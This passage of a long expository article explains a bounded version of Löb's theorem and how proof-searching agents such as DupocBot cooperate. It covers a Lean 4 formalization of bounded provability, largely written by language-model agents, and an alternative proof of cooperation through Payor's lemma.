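where lg is the logarithm to base 2. It means that for every constant c, f(k) exceeds e(c·lg k) once k is large enough. Under this condition, if there is a number k₁ such that

S ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k₂ such that

S ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

The journal version lets e be any increasing computable function. Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is at most a constant times n, which reduces the growth condition to f(k) ≻ O(lg k). For DupocBot, f(k) = k, so any polynomial e satisfies the growth condition, because every power of lg k grows more slowly than k. An exponential e does not, because if e(n) = 2ⁿ, then e(c·lg k) = kᶜ, which is larger than k when c > 1.

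### The proof, with the lengths written in

The proof follows the ten steps of the ordinary one, but it needs a second, smaller limit on proof length, g(k). g(k) must outgrow every constant multiple of lg k, while e(g(k)) must stay well below f(k). If f(k) = k and e is linear, g(k) can be the square root of k, rounded down. In the table, f and g stand for f(k) and g(k), and C is a constant that may differ from line to line.

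| Step | Ordinary proof | Bounded proof, for all large k | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) | one proof covers every k |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | □_a (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))) | a = C·lg k |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | □_g ψ(k) → □_b (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) | b = g + C·lg k |
| 4, 5 | □ψ → □□ψ, and distribution | □_g ψ(k) → □_d □_g ψ(k), and distribution | d = e(g) + C·lg k |
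| 6 | □ψ → □φ | □_g ψ(k) → □_h p(k) | h = g + e(g) + C·lg k |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | □_g ψ(k) → p(k) | needs h ≤ f |
| 8 | ψ | ψ(k) | one proof of N characters covers every k |
| 9 | □ψ | □_g ψ(k) | needs N + C·lg k ≤ g |
| 10 | φ | p(k) | one proof covers every k |

Step 1 uses a diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable, which gives a single formula ψ(k), and S proves the equivalence for all k together. Step 2 needs the equivalence for one particular k. Adding a line to the general proof with the number k filled in proves this case, and it lengthens the proof by only as many characters as it takes to write k a few times.

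Distribution was free in the ordinary proof. Here, joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B about as long as both together, so the lengths in steps 3 and 4 add up. Step 5 is the expensive one. It turns a proof of ψ(k) into a proof that this proof exists and fits into g(k) characters, at a cost of about e(g(k)). (Someone also has to compute g(k) inside the proof, which is cheap if g is a simple function such as the square root.)

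As before, step 7 uses the theorem's hypothesis. This hypothesis applies only to proofs of p(k) with at most f(k) characters, so the total from step 6 must not exceed f(k). The total is within this limit for large k because e(g(k)) is small compared with f(k).

At step 8, S has a proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k. The proof's length N doesn't depend on k, since k occurs in it only as a variable. As before, adding a line that names a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) for that k. This proof has N + C·lg k characters, which is less than g(k) for large k. S can prove this bound too, which gives steps 9 and 10.

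Steps 2 and 9 would fail if S wrote numbers in unary. A million takes 20 binary digits, but it takes over a million characters in the notation logicians often use for PA, which writes it as 0 followed by a million successor signs. If k is a million, that exceeds the budget f(k) = k and is a thousand times g(k). A proof system can write numbers in logarithmic length without special digits. The system of Duclaux and colleagues has only 0, 1, addition, multiplication and the order relation, but it can write 13 as 1+(1+1)·((1+1)·(1+(1+1))), and each further binary digit adds a few symbols.

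Suppose, for illustration, that N is a million, C is 1,000, and e(n) is 100n. With g(k) = √k, step 9 requires √k to exceed 1,000,000 + 1,000·lg k, which happens once k passes about 1.1 trillion. Step 7 holds at much smaller values of k. If g(k) is k/200 instead, both steps hold from about 206 million on. The threshold the proof gives therefore depends on choices within the proof, and a shorter argument might lower it further.

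The regress that seemed to rule out cooperation doesn't occur. At step 9, the finished proof of p(k) describes a proof of ψ(k) that is shorter than itself. The proof of ψ(k) derives only what would follow if a proof of ψ(k) existed, without exhibiting any proof of p(k).

### What the proof system has to provide

Critch and colleagues list four assumptions about S, which they regard as typical of real proof systems:

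- S can express every computable function. The programs are computable functions, and so are f, g and the check that a string is a proof. The diagonal lemma in step 1 also depends on this.
- S can write the number k in O(lg k) characters. Steps 2 and 9 rely on it.
- S lets a proof define an abbreviation and expand it later. ψ(k) and the agents' source code appear many times in the argument, often inside one another, and writing them out each time could make the proofs much longer.
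- There is a constant such that, for any proof of n characters, one can write a proof of at most that constant times n characters which verifies the first. Step 5 relies on this.

The theorem depends most on the last assumption. The three authors justify it by noting that a computer can check proofs in realistic systems in linear time. But a proof in S that the check succeeds has to record the computation in the language of arithmetic, and if it describes the checker's state after every step, its length can easily grow faster than linearly. The theorem still holds in that case, because any polynomial bound is enough when f(k) = k. Duclaux and colleagues fix one concrete system and formalize it in Lean, rather than working from a list of assumptions about an unspecified system.

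The assumption, worded as a fact about what "one can write", is also a statement about S from the outside. But step 5 is a line of a proof in S, so S itself has to prove that every short proof has a reasonably short verification. This is bounded inner necessitation, and as with ordinary inner necessitation, it is not enough for us to know that it is true.

### Reading the growth condition correctly

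The growth condition has to hold for every constant c. In the 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues define f(k) ≻ O(lg k) more loosely, requiring only that f(k) exceed c·lg k for *some* positive c, and the theorem fails under that definition. Suppose S writes numbers in binary and every proof ends with its conclusion written out in full. Let f(k) be lg k, rounded down, and let p(k) be the false statement k ≠ k. A text of f(k) characters is too short to contain the number k, so it can't be a proof of p(k). S can prove this for all k, so it proves that □_f(k) p(k) is always false, and the hypothesis of the theorem holds trivially. The theorem would then imply that S proves k ≠ k for large k. This problem doesn't affect the results in the 2022 paper, since they all use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2.

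The inequality in step 7 also has to be provable in S, not just true. For an example of what goes wrong otherwise, assume e is linear and define a budget f that depends on the consistency of S. Let f(k) be (lg k)² as long as no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction. If some number m does, f stays at (lg m)² until lg k overtakes it, and from then on f(k) is lg k (all rounded down). S is consistent, so f(k) is always (lg k)², which outgrows every multiple of lg k. Let p(k) be the statement that lg k has not overtaken (lg m)² for any m that codes a contradiction. If p(k) is false, f(k) is only lg k, and no proof of p(k) is that short, because it would have to contain the number k. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves the hypothesis for all k. From the conclusion, S could derive its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

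The trouble in this example is that S can't prove how fast f grows. This doesn't arise for f(k) = k, as long as S can also prove the bound on e. Levine lists it as an open problem to establish "internal domination" (presumably this requirement) for a specific system and then repair the cooperation argument so that it gives an explicit threshold. He suggests starting by implementing bounded proof search in a weak system for two fully specified agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

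The threshold is finite, although it may be far too large for any real computer. The theorem asserts from outside S that there is a number k₂ for which S has a certain proof, and k₂ is written out in that proof, so it is an ordinary number. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised an early objection to the preprint. PA has models with infinitely large "numbers", and an agent reasoning in PA can't tell whether it is in one. Stevens worried that the threshold might be such a number, which would make the theorem useless to an agent with an ordinary finite budget. But Stevens gets an infinite threshold only by reinterpreting the whole theorem inside the model, including the words "S proves". The agents don't work inside a model either, since they search through finite strings.

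### DupocBot against itself

Let p(k) be the sentence [DupocBot(k)(DupocBot(k)) = C], and let f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. The theorem's hypothesis is then that S proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, p(k) is true. This follows from the program's code, because if there is such a proof, the search finds it or another one, and the program returns C.

The theorem gives a threshold k₂ and one proof, of length M, that p(k) holds for all k > k₂. Adding a line that names a particular k gives a proof of p(k) with about M + C·lg k characters. For large k this is less than k, so the proof is within the search limit, and both copies find a proof and cooperate. This doesn't depend on the soundness of S, because the proof exists whether or not S also proves falsehoods.

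The argument does not depend on the order in which the agents search the strings. Critch and colleagues point out that if the agents tried the proof of their mutual cooperation first, both would stop in a fraction of a second. This helps only when a proof exists. Before returning D, DupocBot(k) must rule out every remaining string or have a quicker way to establish that none is a proof.

The theorem also covers agents that randomize. In the same paper, an agent looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. The self-fulfilling statement is that the agent cooperates with probability at least q. When k is large and q is at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are known to be independent. With q = 0.9, these bounds are 0.8 and 0.81.

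### Cooperation between different agents

For two agents with different code, p(k) has to change slightly, as it did for two different FairBots. Suppose each agent cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that the other cooperates, and let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of p(k) can be turned into a proof of either half by adding a few characters, say c. If the proof of p(k) has at most k/2 characters, the proof of each half has at most k/2 + c, which is within the limit when k is at least 2c. So S proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for f(k) = k/2, rounded down, and all k > 2c. The bounded theorem then implies that both agents cooperate for large k.

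Critch and colleagues use this argument for CIMCIC(k), an agent that cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Adding a few characters to a proof that both agents cooperate turns it into a proof of this conditional. When k is large, CIMCIC(k) therefore cooperates with DupocBot(k) and with itself, even though two CIMCIC(k) agents might seem stuck waiting for each other.

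The agents so far share the same k. Different budgets create a new difficulty. Suppose one agent is DupocBot(1,000) and the other is DupocBot(n), where n is a 2,000-digit number with no pattern. If a proof about an agent has to contain the agent's source code, the first agent can't find a proof about the second, because n alone is longer than the first agent's budget allows. The first agent therefore defects, however cooperative its opponent is.

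Critch solves this by letting the budget grow with the length of the opponent's source code. Let G be an increasing function. A family of agents A_k is G-fair if S proves the following for every k and every opponent Z: if there is a proof of at most k + G(length of Z) characters that Z cooperates with A_k, then A_k cooperates with Z. A G-fair agent may also cooperate in other cases, and it may run any kind of search, or none, as long as S proves that it reciprocates cooperation that has a short enough proof.

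If k outgrows e(c·lg k) and G(ℓ) outgrows e(c·ℓ) for every constant c, then any two G-fair families A and B cooperate once their budgets are large enough. Specifically, there is a number r such that A_m and B_n both cooperate whenever m and n are greater than r, even if one budget is vastly larger than the other. The source code of A_m and B_n has about lg m and lg n characters respectively, plus a constant, so the length of a proof about the pair depends on the larger of lg m and lg n. If an agent's own budget is the larger one, its k allows a long enough proof. If the opponent's budget is larger, the opponent's source code is also longer, so G allows a long enough proof.

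A G-fair agent can be exploitable. CooperateBot, for example, is G-fair for every G because it cooperates with everyone. DupocBot with the added allowance G is both G-fair and unexploitable, so it reaches mutual cooperation with every member of a large class and never cooperates with an agent that defects against it. However, it defects against some agents that would have cooperated, because their code is too complicated for a short proof that they cooperate. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it gives programmers a reason to write agents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

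### Why the tables no longer decide matches

In principle, we can find the outcome of a match between bounded agents for any particular k by running them, because both programs halt. In practice, 100ᵏ strings are too many to check, and we couldn't infer the outcome for other values of k from the result. The tables of truth values gave the outcome for FairBot and PrudentBot in a few rows, but they don't work for □ₖ.

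If □(A → B) and □A are true at a world in a Kripke frame, so is □B. Bounded provability lacks this property. Suppose the limit k is 1,000 characters, and the shortest proofs of A → B and of A have 800 characters each. Joining them gives a proof of B with over 1,600 characters, and B may have no proof within the limit. In that case □ₖ(A → B) and □ₖA are true but □ₖB is false, which can't happen at any world in a Kripke frame.

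Other inferences that GL allows also fail for □ₖ. A theorem of S may have no proof within k characters, so □ₖ can fail even for a tautology if it is long. S can also prove two sentences equivalent when only one of them has a proof within the limit. For example, if A has a short proof, the sentence "A and A and A…", repeated until it has more than k characters, still has no proof within k characters. The calculation by ranks and the fixed-point theorem both rely on replacing formulas inside boxes with equivalent ones. This replacement is not always valid for □ₖ, so an agent's move can depend on the wording of its test as well as on its modal formula.

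Limiting proof length also changes what S can prove about failed searches. PrudentBot's second test needs PA+1 because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. For each k, however, PA can prove that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot, because the search covers finitely many strings and PA can check that none of them is a proof that DefectBot cooperates. In general, for any k and φ, PA proves either □ₖφ or ¬□ₖφ. The world at rank 0, where every boxed formula is true, therefore doesn't represent a possibility that PA has to leave open about □ₖ.

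The question is now how long these proofs are. A proof that goes through 100ᵏ strings is far longer than k, so an opponent with the same budget can't find it. Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing three statements, which come apart when φ is "CooperateBot cooperates" and the budget is 10 characters:

| Statement | In the example |
|---|---|
| φ has no proof within the budget | True, since 10 characters are too few |
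| ¬φ has a proof within the budget | False, since φ is true |
| S proves that φ has no proof within the budget | True, but going through the strings takes far more than 10 characters |

In a match, an agent can use the third fact only if the fact has a proof within the agent's own search limit. There may be a shorter proof than the one that goes through every string, but GL cannot express proof lengths, so it cannot express whether that proof fits within the limit.

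Results carry over to bounded agents more easily when every search in the match succeeds than when one agent has to prove that another's search fails. If every search succeeds, the proof in GL has finitely many steps, and one can often repeat it with bounded boxes by keeping track of the lengths, as in the ten steps above. But a bounded PrudentBot would need a short proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is DupocBot(k), that means a short proof that a search of up to 100ᵏ strings finds nothing.

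## How was the limited-search theory checked in Lean, and what did it cost?

Two papers from 2026 formalize agents with limited proof search in Lean. The shorter one, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, is from ICML's *3rd AI for Math Workshop*. Levine lists its authors as Duclaux, Formenti, Cobben, Schölkopf and Jin. The longer one, by these five and Terry Jingchen Zhang, constructs a specific proof system and proves bounded inner necessitation for it, the step that earlier work on bounded agents had assumed.

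### Forty-five matches and a pipeline

The workshop paper covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program's match against a copy of itself. The authors wrote a Lean proof of the outcome for every pair by hand. They then built a pipeline of language-model agents that takes a strategy described in ordinary language and returns an outcome theorem checked by Lean. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 theorems without help. Its five failures only left theorems unproved, because Lean's kernel rejects wrong proofs. The test was easier than research would be, since the authors already knew that all 45 theorems had proofs.

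Levine cites this work as the machine check of Löbian cooperation. How much it establishes depends on how the library represents proof search, which the abstract doesn't specify. A library can treat "φ has a proof of length at most k" as an unspecified relation and assume it has whatever properties the bounded Löb theorem requires. The results then hold for any proof system that meets those assumptions, but someone still has to show that one does. A library can instead define the relation from the rules of a particular proof system, as Duclaux and colleagues do in the longer paper.

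The workshop paper claims the first Lean 4 formalization of game theory with proof-searching programs, and the longer paper claims, to its authors' knowledge, the first mechanization of the version with limited resources. The longer paper does not cite the workshop paper or say what it reuses from it.

### A proof system with two names for the moves

The proof system S of Duclaux and colleagues is PA with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, which stand for the moves. One axiom governs them:

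(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0).

The axiom doesn't specify which constant is 0 and which is 1. In the standard reading c_C is 0, and in the swapped reading c_C is 1. S treats the two constants alike, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. S includes a second copy of the axiom with the constants exchanged, so a line that uses the axiom is still an axiom after the exchange. This symmetry later determines the outcome of a match between DupocBot and its mirror image.

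The symmetry also complicates ordinary statements about moves, because S can prove only what holds in both readings. Suppose the sentence "CooperateBot plays c_C" referred to CooperateBot by a fixed code number that stores its move as 0. The sentence would mean that CooperateBot returns 0 under the standard reading, which is true, but that it returns 1 under the swapped reading, which is false. S could not prove the sentence, so DupocBot would defect against CooperateBot at every budget.

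A program's name in S must therefore change meaning along with the constants. Duclaux and colleagues define a function that replaces each 0 a program stores as a move with one given value, and each 1 with another. A program's name applies this function, with c_C and c_D as the replacement values, to the program or its mirror image, whichever has the smaller code. The name refers to the program itself in the standard reading, and to the program with C and D exchanged in the swapped reading. In the swapped reading, "CooperateBot plays c_C" then becomes "DefectBot returns 1", which is true, so S can prove the sentence.

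### What counts as the length of a proof

Proofs in S are trees in the format of the *Foundation* library. Each node of the tree carries a sequent, which is a finite set of formulas with the meaning "at least one of these is true", and follows from neighbouring nodes by a fixed rule. Duclaux and colleagues define the length of a proof as the sum of two counts:

- for every node, 1 plus the number of symbols in its sequent;
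- for every step that concludes "some x has property P" from "t has property P", the number of symbols in t.

A tree with three nodes of 20 symbols each, and none of the steps included in the second count, has length 3 × 21 = 63.

Counting nodes alone would not work. The statement "A or not A" takes only a few nodes to prove, however long A is, so infinitely many proofs would fit within a small budget and the search would never end. The second count fixes a smaller problem. If P does not mention x, then t disappears from the formulas, and without this count a proof could contain an arbitrarily long t without adding to its size.

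With this definition, only finitely many proofs have length at most k, and Duclaux and colleagues give an explicit bound B(k) on the code numbers of those proofs. They can then write bounded provability as a formula of arithmetic, □ₖφ, which means that some number d below B(k) codes a proof of φ with length at most k. Because d is bounded, checking the formula takes only a finite search. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so DupocBot(k) can never find a proof of a sentence with more than k symbols.

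### Programs as numbers

A program in the Lean library is a term built from a few kinds of instruction. It can return a fixed move, run one program against another, or search for a proof. A search instruction contains a budget, a statement to prove, and two instructions, one for success and one for failure. DupocBot(k) searches with budget k for a proof of "my opponent plays C against me", then plays C if it finds one and D if it doesn't.

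"Me" and "my opponent" are placeholders in the statement, which the rules for running a program replace with the two players in the current match. DupocBot can therefore refer to itself without the diagonal lemma, which FairBot needed because it was a formula of arithmetic and not a program that receives its own code.

Every program also has a code number, built by a rule that combines two numbers x and y into one:

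⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)² + y.

For example, ⟨2, 3⟩ = 25 + 3 = 28. To recover the pair from 28, take the largest square that is not above it, 25. Its root gives x + y = 5, the remainder gives y = 3, and so x = 2. A program that searches with budget k for the statement φ, and continues with p on success and q on failure, has the code

⟨6, ⟨k, ⟨code of φ, ⟨code of p, code of q⟩⟩⟩⟩ + 1,

where 6 marks the instruction as a search.

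This rule uses only addition and multiplication, so S can write the code as an expression with k inside it. Written out in full, the expression for DupocBot(k) contains k six times, whatever the value of k. In binary notation, each occurrence takes a number of symbols proportional to lg k, which is short enough for the bounded Löb theorem.

### Running a program without running it

The library's evaluator defines what a program plays. Lean accepts a recursive definition only if the recursion provably ends, but simulation can go on forever. For example, MirrorBot, an auxiliary program, runs its opponent against MirrorBot and copies the opponent's move, so two MirrorBots would call each other forever.

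Duclaux and colleagues solve this with fuel, a number that limits how far the evaluation can go. If the fuel runs out, the evaluator stops without returning a move. Once some amount of fuel is enough to return a move, adding more never changes that move, so "p plays a" can mean that the evaluator returns a for some amount of fuel. When two MirrorBots play each other, the evaluator never returns a move, however much fuel it has.

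The evaluator handles a search instruction according to whether S has a proof of length at most k, without going through the proofs one at a time. The evaluator is a relation in arithmetic, so S can express and prove statements about what programs play. This is not circular, because □ₖ depends only on the rules of S, which do not mention programs.

DupocBot's search would take far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues prove in Lean what the program would do. DupocBot searches for a proof in S with at most k symbols. Lean's kernel has checked a different proof, which shows only that such a proof exists.

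Every outcome theorem in the library holds either for every budget or for every sufficiently large budget. For example, DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k, because S proves only truths and "DefectBot cooperates" is false. Outcomes that hold only for sufficiently large budgets require S to have a short enough proof of some statement.

DupocBot's cooperation with CooperateBot shows how to establish that such a proof exists without writing it. The sentence "for all k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)" is true in every model of PA, in both readings of the constants, so S proves it by Gödel's completeness theorem. That proof has some fixed length N, so its application to a particular k fits within DupocBot's budget once k is large enough. The argument does not determine N, because the completeness theorem gives no proof lengths.

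### DupocBot against itself in Lean

Let φ(k) be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". Nobody can tell whether φ(k) is true before knowing whether the search for its proof succeeds, so the argument for CooperateBot does not apply. The Lean proof combines the completeness theorem with the bounded Löb theorem instead:

1. Take any model V of PA and either reading of the constants. Suppose that □ₖφ(k) is true in V. Then the search instruction succeeds in V, and DupocBot(k) plays C there. So □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) is true in V.
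2. Since V was arbitrary, S proves "for all k, □ₖφ(k) → φ(k)", by the completeness theorem.
3. By the bounded Löb theorem, there is a threshold k₂ such that φ(k) has a proof of length at most k for every k above k₂.
4. Each copy's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

In the swapped reading, step 1 is about a mirror image of DupocBot that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same reasoning, this bot defects against itself if it can find a proof that it does.

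The first two steps follow easily from the definition of the evaluator. Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because the bounded Löb theorem holds only for proof systems with certain properties. Earlier work assumed four such properties, and three of them gave little trouble. S can express every computable function because it contains PA, and it can write numbers in binary. The third property is support for abbreviations inside proofs, which the Lean proof doesn't use. The fourth is bounded inner necessitation.

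### Proving that a short proof is cheap to verify

Earlier work assumed that S can verify a proof of ℓ symbols in at most a constant times ℓ symbols. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ.

A polynomial-length verification in S that a proof exists has to establish that the proof's code number exists without writing it out, because the number is far too long. *Foundation* codes a finite set by the binary digits of a number, so a sequent that contains the formula with code n has a code with more than n digits. The number of different formulas grows exponentially with their length, so most formulas have codes that are exponentially large compared with their length, and a sequent containing one has a code with exponentially many digits. Expressions built from addition and multiplication cannot shorten this code enough, since their length must also grow in proportion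 to the number of digits.

The verification must also show that every node in the tree follows by one of the rules, which includes recognizing PA's axioms, comparing formulas, and substituting terms for variables. Finally, it must show that the symbols total at most ℓ. The completeness theorem can supply proofs of general facts about these operations, because one proof of fixed length covers all cases. But it cannot bound the length of a proof that grows with ℓ, so somebody has to describe that proof and count its symbols.

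Even then, proving the bound outside S would not be enough, because the bounded Löb theorem needs S itself to prove it. Duclaux and colleagues use a single argument for all k to show that the bound holds in every model of S, so S proves it by the completeness theorem. Some of these models contain "proofs" of infinite length, so the argument has to cover more than ordinary proofs.

A verification cost that grows as a polynomial of degree 16 is still small enough for the bounded Löb theorem, but the proof needs a smaller inner limit g(k) on proofs of the self-referring sentence ψ(k). The square root of k, which worked with a linear cost, would now allow verifications of up to k⁸ symbols, far beyond the budget k.

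The Lean proof applies inner necessitation only to proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of lg k. Suppose, for illustration, that g(k) is (lg k)² and that the verification of n symbols has size n¹⁶. Verifying g(k) symbols then has size (lg k)³², which is at least k for every k from 3 to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) and smaller than k beyond that. The two are equal at k = 2²⁵⁶ because lg k is then 256, or 2⁸, and its 32nd power is 2²⁵⁶.

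A different g(k) would not make the threshold small. Let N be the length of S's general proof of ψ(k). The inner limit must be at least N, and its 16th power can be at most k, so k must be at least N¹⁶, which is 10⁹⁶ if N is a million. For the same N, a budget of about 206 million was enough in the previous section's illustration, where the overhead was linear.

These figures reflect only what this argument can guarantee, and the true threshold may be much lower. Duclaux and colleagues do not compute a threshold for any match. In principle, one could find N by listing S's proofs until the right one appears, but nobody could complete that search either. The Lean theorem supplies the specific system that Levine's open problem requires and shows that a threshold exists, but its value is still unknown.

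### Lines, days and language models

The formalization has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about two months, and the project's history contains commits (saved changes to the code) on 23 days. Duclaux and colleagues divide the work as follows:

| Step | Days with commits | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| S, programs, evaluator, and the bounded Löb theorem on the assumption of inner necessitation | 4 | 23,000 |
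| Proof of bounded inner necessitation | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches among twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Extension to programs that know only part of their opponent's code | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

(The days add up to 24, presumably because one day has commits for two steps.)

Bounded inner necessitation takes up about 60% of the code. On paper it was one item in a list of assumptions, with a short justification. Commits for this step were made on five days and averaged about 19,000 lines a day, more than anyone could write by hand. Language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the Lean code, while the human authors designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure.

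Duclaux and colleagues do not report what the models cost to run. Garg (2026) gives a figure for a similar approach in *EconCSLib*, a library that formalizes research papers on economics and computation, also with code written by a language model. Formalizing one paper uses a little less than a week's quota of a $200-a-month subscription, or less than $50. The comparison is rough, since the papers differ greatly in difficulty. Bounded inner necessitation alone takes slightly more code than all of Garg's shared components for probability, auctions, matching and other topics, which total about 95,000 lines and are used by eleven fully formalized papers.

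The first step shows why checking a formalization for gaps and extra axioms is not enough. After that step, Lean had already accepted a proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself, but the theorem had bounded inner necessitation as a hypothesis. Because the assumption was part of the theorem's statement, the proof contained no "sorry" and added no axioms, so it would have passed such a check. O'Connor's version of Gödel's second theorem has the same weakness.

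*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* shows the same limitation in another part of game theory. Its build fails automatically if any of 56 definitions and theorems comes to depend on a new axiom. But its results rest on one assumption about the outside world, that an external statement of a player's intention is accurate. The user must supply this assumption as a condition, so it does not appear in a list of axioms, and someone has to read the theorem statements to find it.

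### What a reader has to trust

The outcome theorems of Duclaux and colleagues depend on Lean's kernel and three standard axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another concerns grouping equivalent objects into classes, and the third is the axiom of choice. Much ordinary mathematics in Lean uses all three, so any doubt about them would apply to that mathematics too.

What the kernel checks can also differ from what the text of a Lean file appears to say. Lean first translates the text into a basic internal language, and a file can change how this translation works. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, points out that someone could redefine the syntax so that a theorem's source code means something different from what it appears to mean. Importing a malicious file can also run code that alters the Lean installation. This is unlikely to happen by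 accident. A reader can guard against it by inspecting the translated statements and rechecking the proofs with a separate program in a clean installation. These checks matter more when agents have written most of the files and no person has read them all.

*Foundation* supplies the definitions of formulas, derivations, PA and the basic proof predicate. The kernel has checked its theorems, but a reader must still accept that these definitions mean what they should. On top of them, Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions of their own:

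| Definition | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | Which symbols and axioms S has |
| Proof length | How many symbols a proof counts as having |
| Box | Which formula expresses □ₖ |
| Program codes | Which number stands for which program |
| Names of programs | How a sentence of S refers to a program |
| Names of formulas | How a sentence refers to a formula inside a box |
| Templates | How a statement with slots for the players becomes a formula |
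| Guard | Which sentence a search tries to prove |
| Substitution | Which players a simulated program refers to |
| Evaluator | What a program plays |

One file in the code restates all ten for the ordinary natural numbers, and Lean's compiler checks that the restatements stay equivalent to the originals. A reader who wants to judge the definitions can start with that file instead of the 159,000 lines of code.

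The theorems checked by Lean's kernel rule out some mistakes in these definitions. S's axioms cannot be contradictory, because a proof checked in Lean shows that the ordinary numbers satisfy all of them. If B(k) were too small, □ₖ would miss some proofs of length at most k, which would contradict the theorem that □ₖ is true exactly when such a proof exists.

The matches also test the definitions. Suppose the slots for "me" and "my opponent" had been swapped by accident, so that DupocBot searched for a proof that it cooperates with its opponent. Its match against itself would not reveal the error, because both slots would refer to the same program. But against DefectBot, the statement "DupocBot cooperates" would be true exactly when it had a short enough proof, so by the bounded Löb theorem, DupocBot would cooperate at large budgets k. The library contains a proof that DupocBot defects against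 DefectBot at every budget, so the slots are not swapped in this way.

Such tests catch an error only if it changes an outcome that somebody has predicted independently. For example, a slightly wrong symbol count could leave every outcome for large budgets unchanged. The list of ten also omits the code of the programs in the match and the definition of the fixed form in which the library states outcomes, both of which a reader needs for any particular result.

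Garg thinks errors are most likely in translating a paper's statements into Lean. His workflow puts all of a paper's definitions and theorem statements, without proofs, into one short file for people to check. One language model translates the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. He warns that the models may miss the same errors, so a person still has to decide whether the statements match.

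A reader who accepts all ten definitions has a theorem about S, whose budgets count symbols in a tree of sequents. The Python version of DupocBot instead searches through strings of characters, and its proof system is unspecified. If the two length measures differ by at most a polynomial, as they may well do, much of the argument should carry over. But the thresholds would change, and someone would have to prove bounded inner necessitation for DupocBot's proof system too.

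## Can cooperation be proved without Löb's theorem, and would that be easier to verify?

Two agents can reach cooperation by proof without Löb's theorem if they use a slightly different test from FairBot's. The proof uses a lemma by James Payor, which Critch (2023) used in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* to show that a whole group cooperates. The lemma doesn't need inner necessitation, the step from □φ to □□φ whose bounded form took up most of the Lean code for agents with limited search. This simplifies the proof when search is unlimited, but when search is limited, much of the difficulty seems to move from proving cooperation to proving that the agents are unexploitable.

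### Payor's lemma

The lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. The proof is short:

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation and distribution, applied to step 1.
3. PA ⊢ □x → x. Step 2 and the hypothesis.
4. PA ⊢ □(□x → x). Necessitation, applied to step 3.
5. PA ⊢ x. Step 4 and the hypothesis again.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if it verifies its own cooperation, it cooperates. Under this reading, the lemma's hypothesis is that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy.

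Step 3 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. From there, Löb's proof needs a self-referring sentence and inner necessitation, whereas Payor's uses its own hypothesis a second time. Step 3 derives Löb's hypothesis from Payor's, so Payor's is harder to satisfy and the lemma is weaker than Löb's theorem.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that Payor's lemma holds in every normal modal logic, because its proof uses only necessitation and distribution. Löb's theorem does not hold in all of these logics. If a consistent logic has □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, adding Löb's theorem would make every sentence provable, while Payor's lemma holds there and the logic stays consistent.

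Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the new proof of cooperation and about 18 for the old one, but the 18 include a proof of Löb's theorem. The new proof therefore saves very little work in a Lean library that already contains the theorem.

### Two agents

A Payor-style FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove "if it is provable that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With p for its move and q for its opponent's, the equation is p ↔ □(□p → q). Two such agents play

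p ↔ □(□p → q) and q ↔ □(□q → p).

The proof that both agents cooperate follows the lemma's pattern. Since p implies □q → p, □p implies □(□q → p), which is equivalent to q by the second equation. PA therefore proves □p → q. By necessitation it also proves □(□p → q), which is equivalent to p by the first equation. Since PA proves p, it also proves □p, and q then follows from □p → q.

Kripke frames give the same result. Suppose p is false at some world w. Then w sees a world v where □p is true and q is false. Since q is false at v, v sees a world u where □q is true and p is false. But □p is true at v, so p must be true at u, a contradiction. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* contrasts these two steps with the four worlds its author needed for ordinary FairBots.

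This argument works in any frame at all, including those that GL excludes. Take a single world that sees only itself, where □ makes no difference. The equations of two ordinary FairBots become p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which mutual defection also satisfies. The Payor-style equations become p ↔ (p → q) and q ↔ (q → p), and their only solution is mutual cooperation. (If p were false, p → q would be true, and so p would be true.)

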